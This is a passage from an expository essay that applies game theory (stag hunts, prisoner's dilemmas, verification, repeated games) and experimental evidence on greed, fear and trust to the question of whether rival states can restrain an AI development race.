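A government rarely knows how much its rival values a lone lead. As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a state with stag hunt payoffs can hold back only if there is at most a certain chance that its rival will race no matter what. This limit equals one minus the trust threshold. It is 1/3 in the original stag hunt, but falls to 1/11 if a worse defeat lowers S to −8. A state that sees a 20% chance of facing such a rival could hold back in the first case, but in the second its suspicion is enough to start a race.

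A small increase in the share of determined racers can make every state race. Suppose S is −8, which puts the limit at 1/11, or about 9.1%. If everyone knows that 10% of states are determined racers, every state races, even though in 81% of pairs neither state is a determined racer and both would have preferred joint restraint. If the share were 9%, every pair without a determined racer could hold back.

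Suspicion can also reinforce itself. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that a nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is pursuing them. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a common mistake, in which a government that is sure its own arms threaten nobody takes any objection as proof that the objector has aggressive plans, and arms further. Britain made the opposite mistake with Hitler. It treated him as an insecure leader with limited grievances, and conciliation failed because he was a determined expansionist.

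Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three sources of such errors. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. Misperception is seeing the rival's actions wrongly. Misunderstanding is not knowing how the rival has perceived one's own actions. They cite Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a significant escalation.

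### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling (1958) used this story in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* to ask whether a small temptation to strike first could grow as each side worried about the other's worries, and whether this could happen to two rational players or only to panicky ones.

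In the example that Schelling (1980) works through, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a war that both start 0, and being the victim −0.5. This is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2. He then adds a known probability that each side will attack even when it has decided not to, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. The payoffs for deciding to attack or hold back become:

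| Chance of such an attack by each side | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Neither side's basic preferences have changed between the first row and the last. The suspicion alone has produced a prisoner's dilemma.

The fear does not build up gradually, though. If each side's chance of such an attack is below 50%, both can see that neither has enough reason to strike first, so worrying about the other's worries adds nothing. If either side's chance is above 50%, both attack. Schelling gets a gradual spiral only by changing how the players decide. In his revised version, a homeowner becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, which frightens the burglar. Similarly, a country's warning system that is quicker to recognise a real attack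 is also more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. If fear leads one side to act on weaker evidence, the other has more reason to fear a false alarm.

A state can sometimes gain by weakening its own ability to attack. Suppose that A has a 20% chance of attacking even if it decides not to, and B has a 60% chance. If B decides to hold back, A expects 0.2 from attacking and 0.12 from holding back. A therefore attacks, B anticipates this and attacks too, and both get 0. If A could not attack by surprise, it would expect 0 from attacking and 0.08 from holding back, so both would decide to hold back. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since they cannot do business without both.

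### How a small chance of hostility can spread

In Schelling's basic model, a small enough suspicion is harmless. Baliga and Sjöström find that this need not hold when the cost of building the weapon varies by degrees across states. Each state in their model knows its own cost, c, but not its rival's. A state whose cost is below μ always builds. One whose cost is slightly higher would hold back against a peaceful rival, but builds because its rival might be one that always builds. That gives states with somewhat higher costs a reason to build, and so on.

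Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, d is 12 and μ is 0.1. Only 1% of states would build whatever their rivals did. A state that puts the chance of its rival building at p does better by building if its own cost is below

μ + p(d − μ).

With p at 1%, this cutoff is about 0.22, so 2.2% of states build. With p at 2.2%, the cutoff is about 0.36, so 3.6% build. The share reaches about 10% after five rounds of this reasoning, 30% after ten, and 100% after seventeen. Each state can work through all these rounds before it chooses, rather than arming in stages, and concludes that its rival will build.

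Baliga and Sjöström prove that the only equilibrium is for every state to build if, for every possible cost c, the probability that a rival's cost is c or less is at least c/d. Building can stop spreading if few states are close to switching. For example, if the 99% of states that don't always build all had costs above 1, none of them would build in response to a 1% chance of meeting a builder.

Some states might also have so little to fear from a rival's weapon that they would not build even to match it. If costs ranged evenly up to 15 instead of 10, a fifth of states would be in this position, and building would stop spreading at about 3% of states. If the prize, μ, then rose from 0.1 to 1, the share of states that always build would increase from less than 1% to about 7%, and the total share that builds would reach 25%. A bigger prize can therefore lead many states to build even though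 they would never exploit a restrained rival.

Fear spreads this way only when each side is uncertain about the other's cost. Baliga and Sjöström show that if everyone knew one state's cost, and it was high enough, both states could usually hold back. One government could therefore do much to help both hold back by making its own preferences clear.

Talking may also help, even though every state has a reason to sound peaceful, since it wants its rival to hold back. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the states most eager to build pretend to be doves. States that are fairly eager, but would hold back if sure of their rival, call themselves hawks. Doing so lets them predict what will happen, because two self-declared hawks both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both build. Since these fairly eager states no longer call themselves doves, the chain of suspicion breaks, and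 two peaceful doves can trust each other. If determined builders are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

A peaceful state still sometimes trusts a hostile state that is pretending to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval accord of 1935, in which Britain accepted Hitler's promise to limit the German fleet. Talk also wouldn't help if both states were known to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

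### Reassurance that a hostile state would not copy

Actions can be more convincing than words if a hostile state would lose more by taking them than a peaceful one would. The main result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. A peaceful state has stag hunt payoffs, with R at 2, T at 1, P at 0 and S at −1. A hostile state has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with R at 1, T at 2 and the others unchanged. Each state knows only its own type. The first round is a smaller version of the second, with every payoff multiplied by a factor α.

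The first round reveals the states' types if peaceful states hold back and hostile ones race. Suppose each state sees a 20% chance that the other is peaceful, and α is the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second-round stakes. A hostile state always loses α by holding back in the first round, but gains a 20% chance of exploiting a peaceful rival in the second, which is worth 2. It will therefore fake restraint if α is below 0.4. A peaceful state loses an average of 0.6α by holding back in the first round, but gains a 20% chance of joint restraint in the second, also worth 2. It will therefore hold back if α is no more than about 0.67. The first round thus separates the two types when its stakes are between 40% and 67% of the later ones.

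| Initial trust | Lowest α that deters a hostile state from pretending | Highest α that a peaceful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about each other, object that a gesture will be either too small to prove anything or too dangerous to make. In this model, some gestures always avoid both problems, but when trust is low their range is so narrow that a government could easily miss it. In a laboratory test, Yoder and Haynes found that intermediate stakes helped peaceful players identify each other. However, the players cooperated less than the model predicts, and low initial trust made reassurance harder.

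A gesture of restraint can also become less reassuring as the stakes grow. Suppose trust is 20% and the first step is worth half as much as the final one, so α is 0.5 and restraint is credible. If the final step doubles in value and the first stays the same, α falls to 0.25. A hostile state would now hold back in the first round to get a chance at the second. So a rival that gives up a minor AI project offers little reassurance about what it would do if it had a chance at a decisive one.

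### What verification changes

Inspectors could not have persuaded a state to hold back in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where its rival had no chance to respond. Verification can do more if a state that discovers cheating can start racing too. Detection then shortens the cheater's head start, which lowers T, and gives the betrayed state time to catch up, which raises S.

Let v be the probability that a state detects its rival's racing early enough to respond fully. If it does, both end up with P, as if they had started racing together. The expected payoff is therefore (1 − v)T + vP for a state that races alone and (1 − v)S + vP for a state that holds back alone. The table shows these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with T at 5 and S at 0, and for a game with a much bigger prize and a much worse defeat. R is 4 and P is 2 in both games.

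| Original T and S | v | New T | New S | Greed | Fear | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | None |
| 5 and 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | −1.7 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 20 and −50 | 0.5 | 11 | −24 | 7 | 26 | None |
| 20 and −50 | 0.9 | 3.8 | −3.2 | −0.2 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

Verification turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt once v exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). That threshold is 33% when T is 5, 89% when T is 20 and 98% when T is 100, so a verification system good enough for a modest prize may be inadequate for a large one. Speed matters as much as accuracy. Fudenberg and Koh find that joint pacing can survive only if the lag between developing a model and deploying it is short.

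Turning the game into a stag hunt may not be enough to make states hold back. In the last row of the table, 90% detection produces a stag hunt, but a state should hold back only if it believes there is less than about a 4% chance that its rival is a determined racer.

Inspections can also reduce that suspicion directly. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is secretly racing, and sends inspectors who would discover a secret programme 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that B is racing falls to 1/11. That is just low enough for A to hold back in the stag hunt with S at −8. Jervis cautions that inspections cannot guarantee that a rival will not develop aggressive intentions later, and this holds even if the inspections are perfect.

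More suspicious inspectors would catch more cheating but also raise more false alarms. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, each state has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a restrained rival is racing, and that a single error makes both race. Joint restraint would then be worth about 3.6 instead of 4, and the trust threshold would rise from 67% to 89%.

Verification is least useful when the threshold is close to 1 and detection is imperfect. If S is −98 in the original stag hunt, the threshold is 100/101, so A can hold back only if the chance that B is racing is at most about 1%. If A starts with a 50% suspicion, the same inspectors would reduce it only to 9%. A would need inspectors who caught 99% of secret programmes in time.

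## Repeated dealings and a prize that ends the game

A response to cheating matters more the longer the two states expect to keep dealing with each other. If they choose each year between restraint and racing, a state that races now may gain for a year and then face a racing rival for decades. Restraint can then be worthwhile even if each year on its own is a prisoner's dilemma.

### A stag hunt between strategies

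Skyrms shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. His example sets T at 4, R at 3, P at 2 and S at 1, with a 60% chance of another round after each one. Players either cheat in every round or use the trigger strategy, which is to cooperate until the other player cheats and never cooperate again after that. Two trigger players expect 7.5 each. Someone who always cheats gets 4 from a trigger player in the first round and expects 3 from the later rounds, for a total of 7, so the trigger strategy does better against a trigger player. Against a player who always cheats, always cheating brings 5 and the trigger strategy only 4, so each strategy is the best reply to itself, as in a stag hunt.

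The same thing happens to the prisoner's dilemma with T at 5, R at 4, P at 2 and S at 0. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the current one. It reflects both the state's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. With δ at 0.5, the totals are:

| | B uses the trigger strategy | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the trigger strategy** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
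| **A always races** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

Greed is now −1 and fear is 2, as in the original stag hunt, so the trust threshold is again 2/3.

Repetition lowers greed but leaves fear unchanged. A state that cheats a trigger player gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later round. Those later losses add up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), so over the whole relationship

greed = (T − R) − δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

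fear = P − S.

Fear stays the same because a betrayed state is caught out only once. From the next round on, it races too.

Skyrms finds the informal version of this argument in Thomas Hobbes, whose "Foole" thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement. Hobbes answers that nobody will knowingly accept such a person as a partner again. But the answer works only on someone who expects to meet people who keep agreements. As Skyrms puts it, repetition has turned the problem of cooperation into the problem of the stag hunt without solving it, and a player who always prepares for the worst will still cheat.

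### How much weight the future needs

Joint restraint is an equilibrium if a state that expects its rival to use the trigger strategy does at least as well by using it too. It gets R/(1 − δ) that way and T + δP/(1 − δ) by always racing. Comparing the two gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

S does not appear, because a state that is sure of its rival never expects to be betrayed.

A state that is unsure has to consider S as well. Restraint is risk-dominant (the better bet against a rival equally likely to use either strategy) if greed plus fear is no more than zero, which gives

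δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives this stricter condition from axioms about how players choose between equilibria.

| T, R, P, S | Lowest δ for an equilibrium | Lowest δ for risk dominance | Trust threshold at δ = 0.7 | Trust threshold at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5, 4, 2, 0** | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
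| **5, 4, 2, −8** | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| **8, 4, 2, 0** | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

As before, making defeat worse (lowering S) leaves restraint an equilibrium but makes it harder to trust. Making a lone lead more valuable (raising T) increases both requirements. At a δ of 0.5, for example, restraint is an equilibrium with S at −8, but not with T at 8.

A round lasts as long as a cheat can race before the rival responds, so faster detection has the same effect as more patience. Suppose a state gives next year's payoffs half the weight of this year's. If its rival needs a year to respond, δ is 0.5. If the rival needs six months, δ is about 0.71, which is enough to make restraint an equilibrium even with T at 8. Shorter rounds have smaller payoffs, but shrinking all the payoffs in proportion changes neither condition.

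### Steady growth, a sudden peak and a last round

Multiplying all four payoffs by the same number makes no difference in a game played once, but in a repeated game it matters when the payoffs grow.

Suppose every payoff grows by 20% each round. The next round then counts for 1.2δ instead of δ, and the round after that for (1.2δ)². With constant payoffs, a state needs a δ of at least 0.33 to hold back in the prisoner's dilemma with T at 5, so a state with a δ of 0.3 would cheat. With 20% growth, its effective δ is 0.36, and joint restraint becomes an equilibrium because cheating for a small gain now would put much larger gains at risk. Steady growth in the value of AI could therefore help two states cooperate, provided that the benefits of joint restraint grow along with the temptation to cheat.

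A temporary peak has the opposite effect. If all payoffs are k times as large in the current round and then return to normal, the gain from cheating is k(T − R), but the loss from later punishment is only δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). With T at 5 and δ at 0.5, the gain is k and the loss is 2, so restraint fails if the current round is more than twice as valuable as later ones. With δ at 0.9, it fails only if the current round is more than 18 times as valuable.

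The most extreme peak is a last round. If both states know when it will come, they will both race in it, since no later punishment is possible. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, because both will race in the last round anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues note that racing in every round is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

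Uncertainty about the date stops this reasoning, but a prize that ends the game can still undo restraint if cheating wins it. In the prisoner's dilemma with T at 5 and δ at 0.9, joint restraint is worth 40 in total, while ordinary cheating is worth 23 (5 now and 18 later). But if one round of unopposed racing could win a state a prize and end the rivalry for good, the state would cheat for any prize worth more than 40, because the other state could not respond. Patience still matters, but only because it makes continued restraint more valuable.

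Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a prize of this kind, because the game stops when one side deploys AGI.

A lead that lasts can also weaken punishment before the game ends. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game with a prize of 4 in each round and a final prize of 100. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average and players don't know which will be the last. An unsafe choice moves a player forward 1.5 steps, and a safe one moves it 1 step. A player who makes one unsafe choice while its rival plays safe gets half a step ahead, and it keeps that lead if both play unsafe for the rest of the race.

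### A race in which AGI may arrive at any time

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a race of this kind. In each round, both countries choose whether to hold back or race. AGI arrives with probability 1 − p and ends the game, with the same payoffs as in their one-shot model. With probability p it does not arrive, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI, and they choose again. A country's interim return is

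- C if both hold back,
- D if both race,
- F if it races alone,
- E if it holds back alone.

A country that sticks to one pace until AGI arrives gets its expected AGI payoff plus p/(1 − p) times the interim return, where p is the chance that a round passes without AGI. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, for example, p is 0.9 and the interim return is multiplied by nine.

This example uses the values that made the one-shot model a prisoner's dilemma, with A at 180, B at 20, x at 0.25 and c at 30. The interim returns are 4 for C, 2 for D, 5 for F and 0 for E, so they form a prisoner's dilemma too. If each country had to commit to one pace in advance, joint restraint would not be an equilibrium however distant AGI was, because a country that raced alone would have better odds of winning and would also collect 5 instead of 4 in the meantime.

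Retaliation changes this. Suppose both countries hold back until one races, after which both race until AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues' condition for sustaining restraint can be written as

c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the value to a country of holding back, which avoids the shared loss from a catastrophe and brings the better interim return. The right side is what the country gains in the round when it cheats. AGI might arrive in that round, and cheating improves the country's odds of getting it. If AGI doesn't arrive, the country still collects F once.

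| Chance that AGI arrives each round | Greed over the whole race | Fear over the whole race | Trust threshold | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 6.1 | 36.2 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **70%** | −2.0 | 28.6 | 0.94 | Stag hunt |
| **50%** | −10.5 | 21.0 | 0.67 | Stag hunt |
| **10%** | −41.3 | 5.8 | 0.12 | Stag hunt |

Joint restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is further off, for two reasons. A country that cheats is less likely to get AGI before its rival responds, which lowers both greed and fear, and the countries have longer to enjoy the interim benefits of restraint. The first effect matters more in this example. Even without the interim benefits, joint restraint would be an equilibrium whenever the chance of arrival was below 75% per round.

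The bigger the prize, the lower its chance of arriving in each round must be for restraint to be an equilibrium. With the first-mover advantage at 160, as in the table, that chance must be below about 75%. At 320, it must be below about 39%, and at 1,000, below about 15%.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint can last when AGI is distant enough, provided C is greater than D. If racing is more profitable than restraint in the meantime, a distant arrival can make restraint fail. With C at 2 and D at 4, for example, restraint breaks down again when the chance of arrival falls below about 7%, because the countries would give up too much profit while they waited. AI could well fit this case, since faster development may bring better products long before anyone builds AGI.

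The model may also overstate how effective retaliation is. Each country's odds of winning depend only on what both do in the round when AGI arrives, so a country that cheats but doesn't reach AGI loses its whole advantage as soon as its rival starts racing. If its lead lasted, as it does in the race experiment, retaliation would not restore even odds.

Racing also doesn't bring AGI any closer in this model. Suppose the first-mover advantage is 1,000 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round if both sides hold back. Restraint is an equilibrium if racing leaves that chance unchanged. But if racing by either side raises it to 50%, cheating is worth about 62 more than restraint, because the cheater has a much better chance of finishing before its rival can respond.

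Abraham and colleagues mention that the chance of arrival may also rise as knowledge accumulates. Two countries could then find restraint easy at first and impossible later. If they foresaw this, restraint might fail even earlier, because the prospect of losing future cooperation is what deters them from cheating now.

### Which condition predicts what people do

In laboratory experiments, the risk-dominance condition better predicts whether people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48. After each round, the game continued with a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4. When it ended, the students were randomly rematched, and each played between 23 and 77 repeated games.

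The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round of each repeated game, averaged over the whole session.

| δ | R | Equilibrium? | Risk-dominant? | Trust threshold | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No | No | None | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | Yes | No | 0.81 | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | Yes | No | 0.72 | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 0.38 | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 61% |
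| 3/4 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 85% |

The differences grew with practice. In the first ten rounds of a session, cooperation began at 29% when it was not an equilibrium, 31% when it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 47% when it was both. After more than a hundred rounds, the figures were 6%, 22% and 71%. Even when cooperation was risk-dominant, it fell over time in three of the nine sessions.

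A larger dataset shows a similar pattern. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. The figures are for cooperation in the first round.

| | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Not risk-dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
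| **Risk-dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Risk dominance separates high from low cooperation only slightly better than the equilibrium condition in these averages, partly because many of the games satisfied both conditions or neither. The games that satisfied only the equilibrium condition are more informative, and cooperation in them was close to the level in one-shot games. Very few players cooperated in one such game, where the loss from being betrayed was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation. Its δ was 0.75, above the 0.5 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium but below the 0.9 needed for risk dominance.

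This is evidence that a worse defeat can destroy cooperation without adding to the temptation to cheat. It is weaker evidence about how governments would behave, because they cannot practise an AI race dozens of times with new partners, and the prospect of future rounds affected beginners much less. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% would increase cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first repeated game and 61 in the fifteenth.

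Experience could also make people more or less cooperative. Participants were 12 points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. However, the trigger strategy is harsher than what most of them used. In the 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that two strategies could account for 80% of the later play: always defecting, and tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Against a rival that always races, tit for tat and the trigger strategy lead to the same choices, so the risk-dominance condition is the same for both.

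Trust is harder with more players. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) studied a repeated game in which cooperation succeeded only if everyone cooperated. With two players, the trust threshold was a 1/3 chance that the other would cooperate. With four, it was a 1/3 chance that all three others would, which meant being about 69% sure of each if their choices were independent. First-round cooperation among experienced players fell from 50% with two players to 3.5% with four. Reducing the gain from cheating could offset the effect of adding players, as the theory predicts.

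Letting players talk first had an even larger effect. In a version where fewer than 1% initially cooperated, free-form chat before the game raised initial cooperation to 95%, and cooperation in later rounds reached 80%. But when Boczoń and colleagues lowered the discount factor until cooperation was only just an equilibrium, the benefit of talking disappeared. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) likewise finds that neither standard condition predicts cooperation well when players can communicate, and proposes a different critical discount factor for such games.

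## What experiments show about greed, fear and high stakes

One-shot games, in which two people meet only once, give a cleaner test of greed and fear because neither player has to worry about later punishment. Someone who cares only about their own earnings will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however large greed and fear are. Many people cooperate anyway, so experimenters can change the payoffs and see how many stop.

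### Changing the payoffs

Gächter and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,993 participants. In the preliminary one, 62 people played 15 different prisoner's dilemmas. The two main experiments used eight games in which R was always 500, T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S was between 20 and 180. For the first, they asked 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, to play all eight games without learning their partners' choices until the end. Three students and 39 workers dropped out. In the second, 1,609 online workers played one game each.

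The table averages the cooperation rates over the four pairs of games that differ only in the way described.

| Change in payoffs | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S falls, which raises fear** | 38% to 36% | 50% to 48% | 56% to 55% |
| **T rises from 600 to 800, which raises greed** | 41% to 33% | 54% to 44% | 56% to 55% |
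| **P falls from 400 to 200, and S halves** | 32% to 42% | 46% to 52% | 52% to 59% |

Lowering S had no significant effect in any group. Raising T reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, but not among those who played only one. The most consistent result, shown in the last row, is that people cooperated more when joint cooperation paid much more than joint defection. This was also true in the preliminary experiment. Gächter and colleagues suggest that this is because many people like equal outcomes and larger total earnings, and expect others to like them too.

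The last row does not completely isolate the benefit of cooperation. Gächter and colleagues measured fear as a share of P, so they halved S whenever they halved P. This also halved P minus S, for example from 220 to 110. Lower fear could therefore explain part of the increase, although the first row suggests it explains little.

Greed mattered only in the first main experiment. Gächter and colleagues think this is because participants in that experiment saw T change from game to game and so paid more attention to it. A government that watches the value of a lead in AI grow from year to year may be more like those participants than like people who see a single set of payoffs.

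Participants also estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. Those certain that their partner would cooperate were 43 to 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate, depending on the group, than those certain that their partner would defect. Money can't explain this difference, because defecting paid more whatever their partner did. Many participants seem to have wanted to cooperate if their partner did, so for them a game with the monetary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma was closer to a stag hunt.

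### Disagreement over which motive is stronger

Ahn and colleagues held R and P constant and varied T and S across four one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Greed and fear both helped predict cooperation, and greed had the larger effect. But participants learned the result of each game before playing the next, and Gächter and colleagues point out that this may have influenced later choices. Ahn and colleagues also found that people who had earlier reached the better equilibrium of a coordination game were more likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemmas, especially if they had played the earlier games with the same partner throughout.

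*Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2012) found the opposite. Across three games, fear reduced cooperation considerably more than greed did, even when people kept the same partner.

Pooling earlier studies has not settled how fear and greed affect cooperation. Friederike Mengel's 2018 meta-analysis of 73 games found that fear best explained the differences in cooperation and that greed explained none of them. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed only the 36 prisoner's dilemmas in which joint cooperation gave the highest total payoff, neither fear nor greed had a significant effect, possibly because so few games gave too little statistical power.

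Some experiments cannot separate the motives because they change two things at once. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) gave each participant 11 prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in P, and cooperation fell as P rose. But Gächter and colleagues note that a higher P both increases fear and reduces the benefit of joint cooperation. Engel and Zhurakhovska also measured fear and greed as personal traits by testing how much participants disliked risk and losses and how generous they were. These traits helped explain choices only when the analysis included the other motives.

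Some games meant to test fear may also have given people little to fear. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* argues this about an earlier experiment on differences between men and women. Neither player in that game was tempted to exploit the other, so there was no real risk of exploitation. A new game created that risk by giving the two players different payoffs, and an effect of fear then appeared. The new game resembles the race between a state with stag hunt payoffs and one with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, where one side's greed gives the other a reason to act on its fear.

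### How expectations change the result

*The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* (Ng, Au and Lai, 2024) offers the best explanation for the conflicting results. In one experiment, 184 students in Hong Kong played 48 prisoner's dilemmas. Greed lowered cooperation, but fear had no effect on average. In another experiment, with groups of three to six people, cooperation averaged 25% in games with high fear and low greed, and 13% in games with low fear and high greed.

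Their third experiment, with 210 students, controlled what each player expected by telling them that a robot would choose for their partner and would cooperate with a stated probability. The students then played two games with T at 340 and S at 110. In one, R was 334 and P was 244, so greed was 6 and fear was 134. In the other, R was 206 and P was 116, so greed was 134 and fear was 6. Joint cooperation yielded 90 more than joint defection in both games.

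| Chance that the partner cooperates | Cooperation when greed is 6 and fear is 134 | Cooperation when greed is 134 and fear is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 15% |
| 25% | 6% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% | 40% |
| 75% | 63% | 43% |
| 100% | 74% | 38% |

Fear discouraged cooperation when players expected their partner to defect, and greed discouraged it when they expected cooperation. The payoffs would suggest this pattern. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, a player who cooperates earns less on average than one who defects, by p times greed plus (1 − p) times fear. When p is 50%, this difference is 70 in both games, and the cooperation rates are close. If an experiment reports only an average, either motive can therefore appear stronger, depending on what the participants expect.

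The effects differed in size. The gap between the games was 12 points when the partner was certain to defect and 36 points when the partner was certain to cooperate. Gächter and colleagues suggest that this is because most people who expect their partner to defect want to defect anyway, so more fear changes few decisions.

The table also shows that reassurance raised cooperation much more when greed was low. With greed at 6, where the game is only just a prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of the partner's cooperation from 50% to 100% roughly doubled cooperation. With greed at 134, the same increase had almost no effect. This fits the idea that promises and inspections work best when neither side has much to gain from exploiting the other.

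### Making the stakes larger

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should leave a one-shot game unchanged if the payoffs capture everything the players care about. Stag hunt experiments come close to testing this.

Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared stag hunts with the same trust threshold but different gains from choosing the best reply. Their design also changed how risky the two choices were relative to each other. This can happen in the original stag hunt if T falls from 3 to 2.5 and P rises from 2 to 3. Greed then goes from −1 to −1.5 and fear from 2 to 3, while the threshold stays at 2/3. But racing now yields 2.5 or 3 instead of 2 or 3, so it is safer. Multiplying every payoff by 1.5 would produce the same greed and fear without making racing relatively safer.

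*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes a follow-up that separates these changes. When the cautious choice became relatively safer, people chose it much more often. When the gain from the best reply grew but relative riskiness stayed the same, people made each choice as often as before. The second comparison includes the case where every payoff grows in proportion, so it supports the theory.

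In both experiments, larger payoff differences made players more likely to choose the best reply and more sensitive to the history of play. Higher stakes could therefore make a good start more valuable and a bad one harder to undo.

Television offers much larger sums than a laboratory. At the end of the British game show *Golden Balls*, two finalists secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, they got nothing. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The average jackpot was £13,416, the median £4,300 and the largest £100,150.

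In this game, greed equals half the jackpot, and fear is zero because a player whose opponent steals gets nothing either way. In monetary terms, the game is therefore on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and chicken. A larger jackpot multiplies all the payoffs by the same factor, so a theory based on money alone predicts no change in behaviour.

Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split. Cooperation was highest for small jackpots, fell as jackpots approached the median, and levelled off at around 45% even for very large ones. A fixed aversion to stealing could explain the fall. If a finalist would give up £1,000 to avoid looking greedy on television, stealing from someone who splits becomes attractive only when the jackpot exceeds £2,000. But a fixed aversion doesn't explain why so many finalists still chose to split much larger jackpots. Their discomfort with stealing may have grown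 with the amount.

Finalists also seem to have judged the jackpot against what it could have been. Van den Assem and colleagues found that cooperation depended on this potential size as well as the actual size, particularly in early episodes, when contestants had little idea what was normal for the show. They use the term "big peanuts" for sums that would matter in daily life but seem trivial on the show.

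Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, finalists were not noticeably more likely to split with someone who seemed likely to do the same. One reason may be that fear is zero in this game, so greater confidence that the other player will split only increases the expected cost of splitting. Finalists were, however, less likely to split with someone who had tried to vote them off the show.

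The way payoffs are presented can affect cooperation even when the incentives do not change. Ng and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every payoff, turning gains into losses, and cooperation fell from 35.4% to 32.3%. This small effect suggests that describing an AI race in terms of what a country might lose, rather than what it might gain, could make people slightly less cooperative.

Gächter et al. and Ng et al. used only prisoner's dilemmas, while Battalio et al. used only stag hunts. Their experiments therefore show how people respond to payoffs within each game, but not what happens when rising stakes turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

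### An AI race played for small sums

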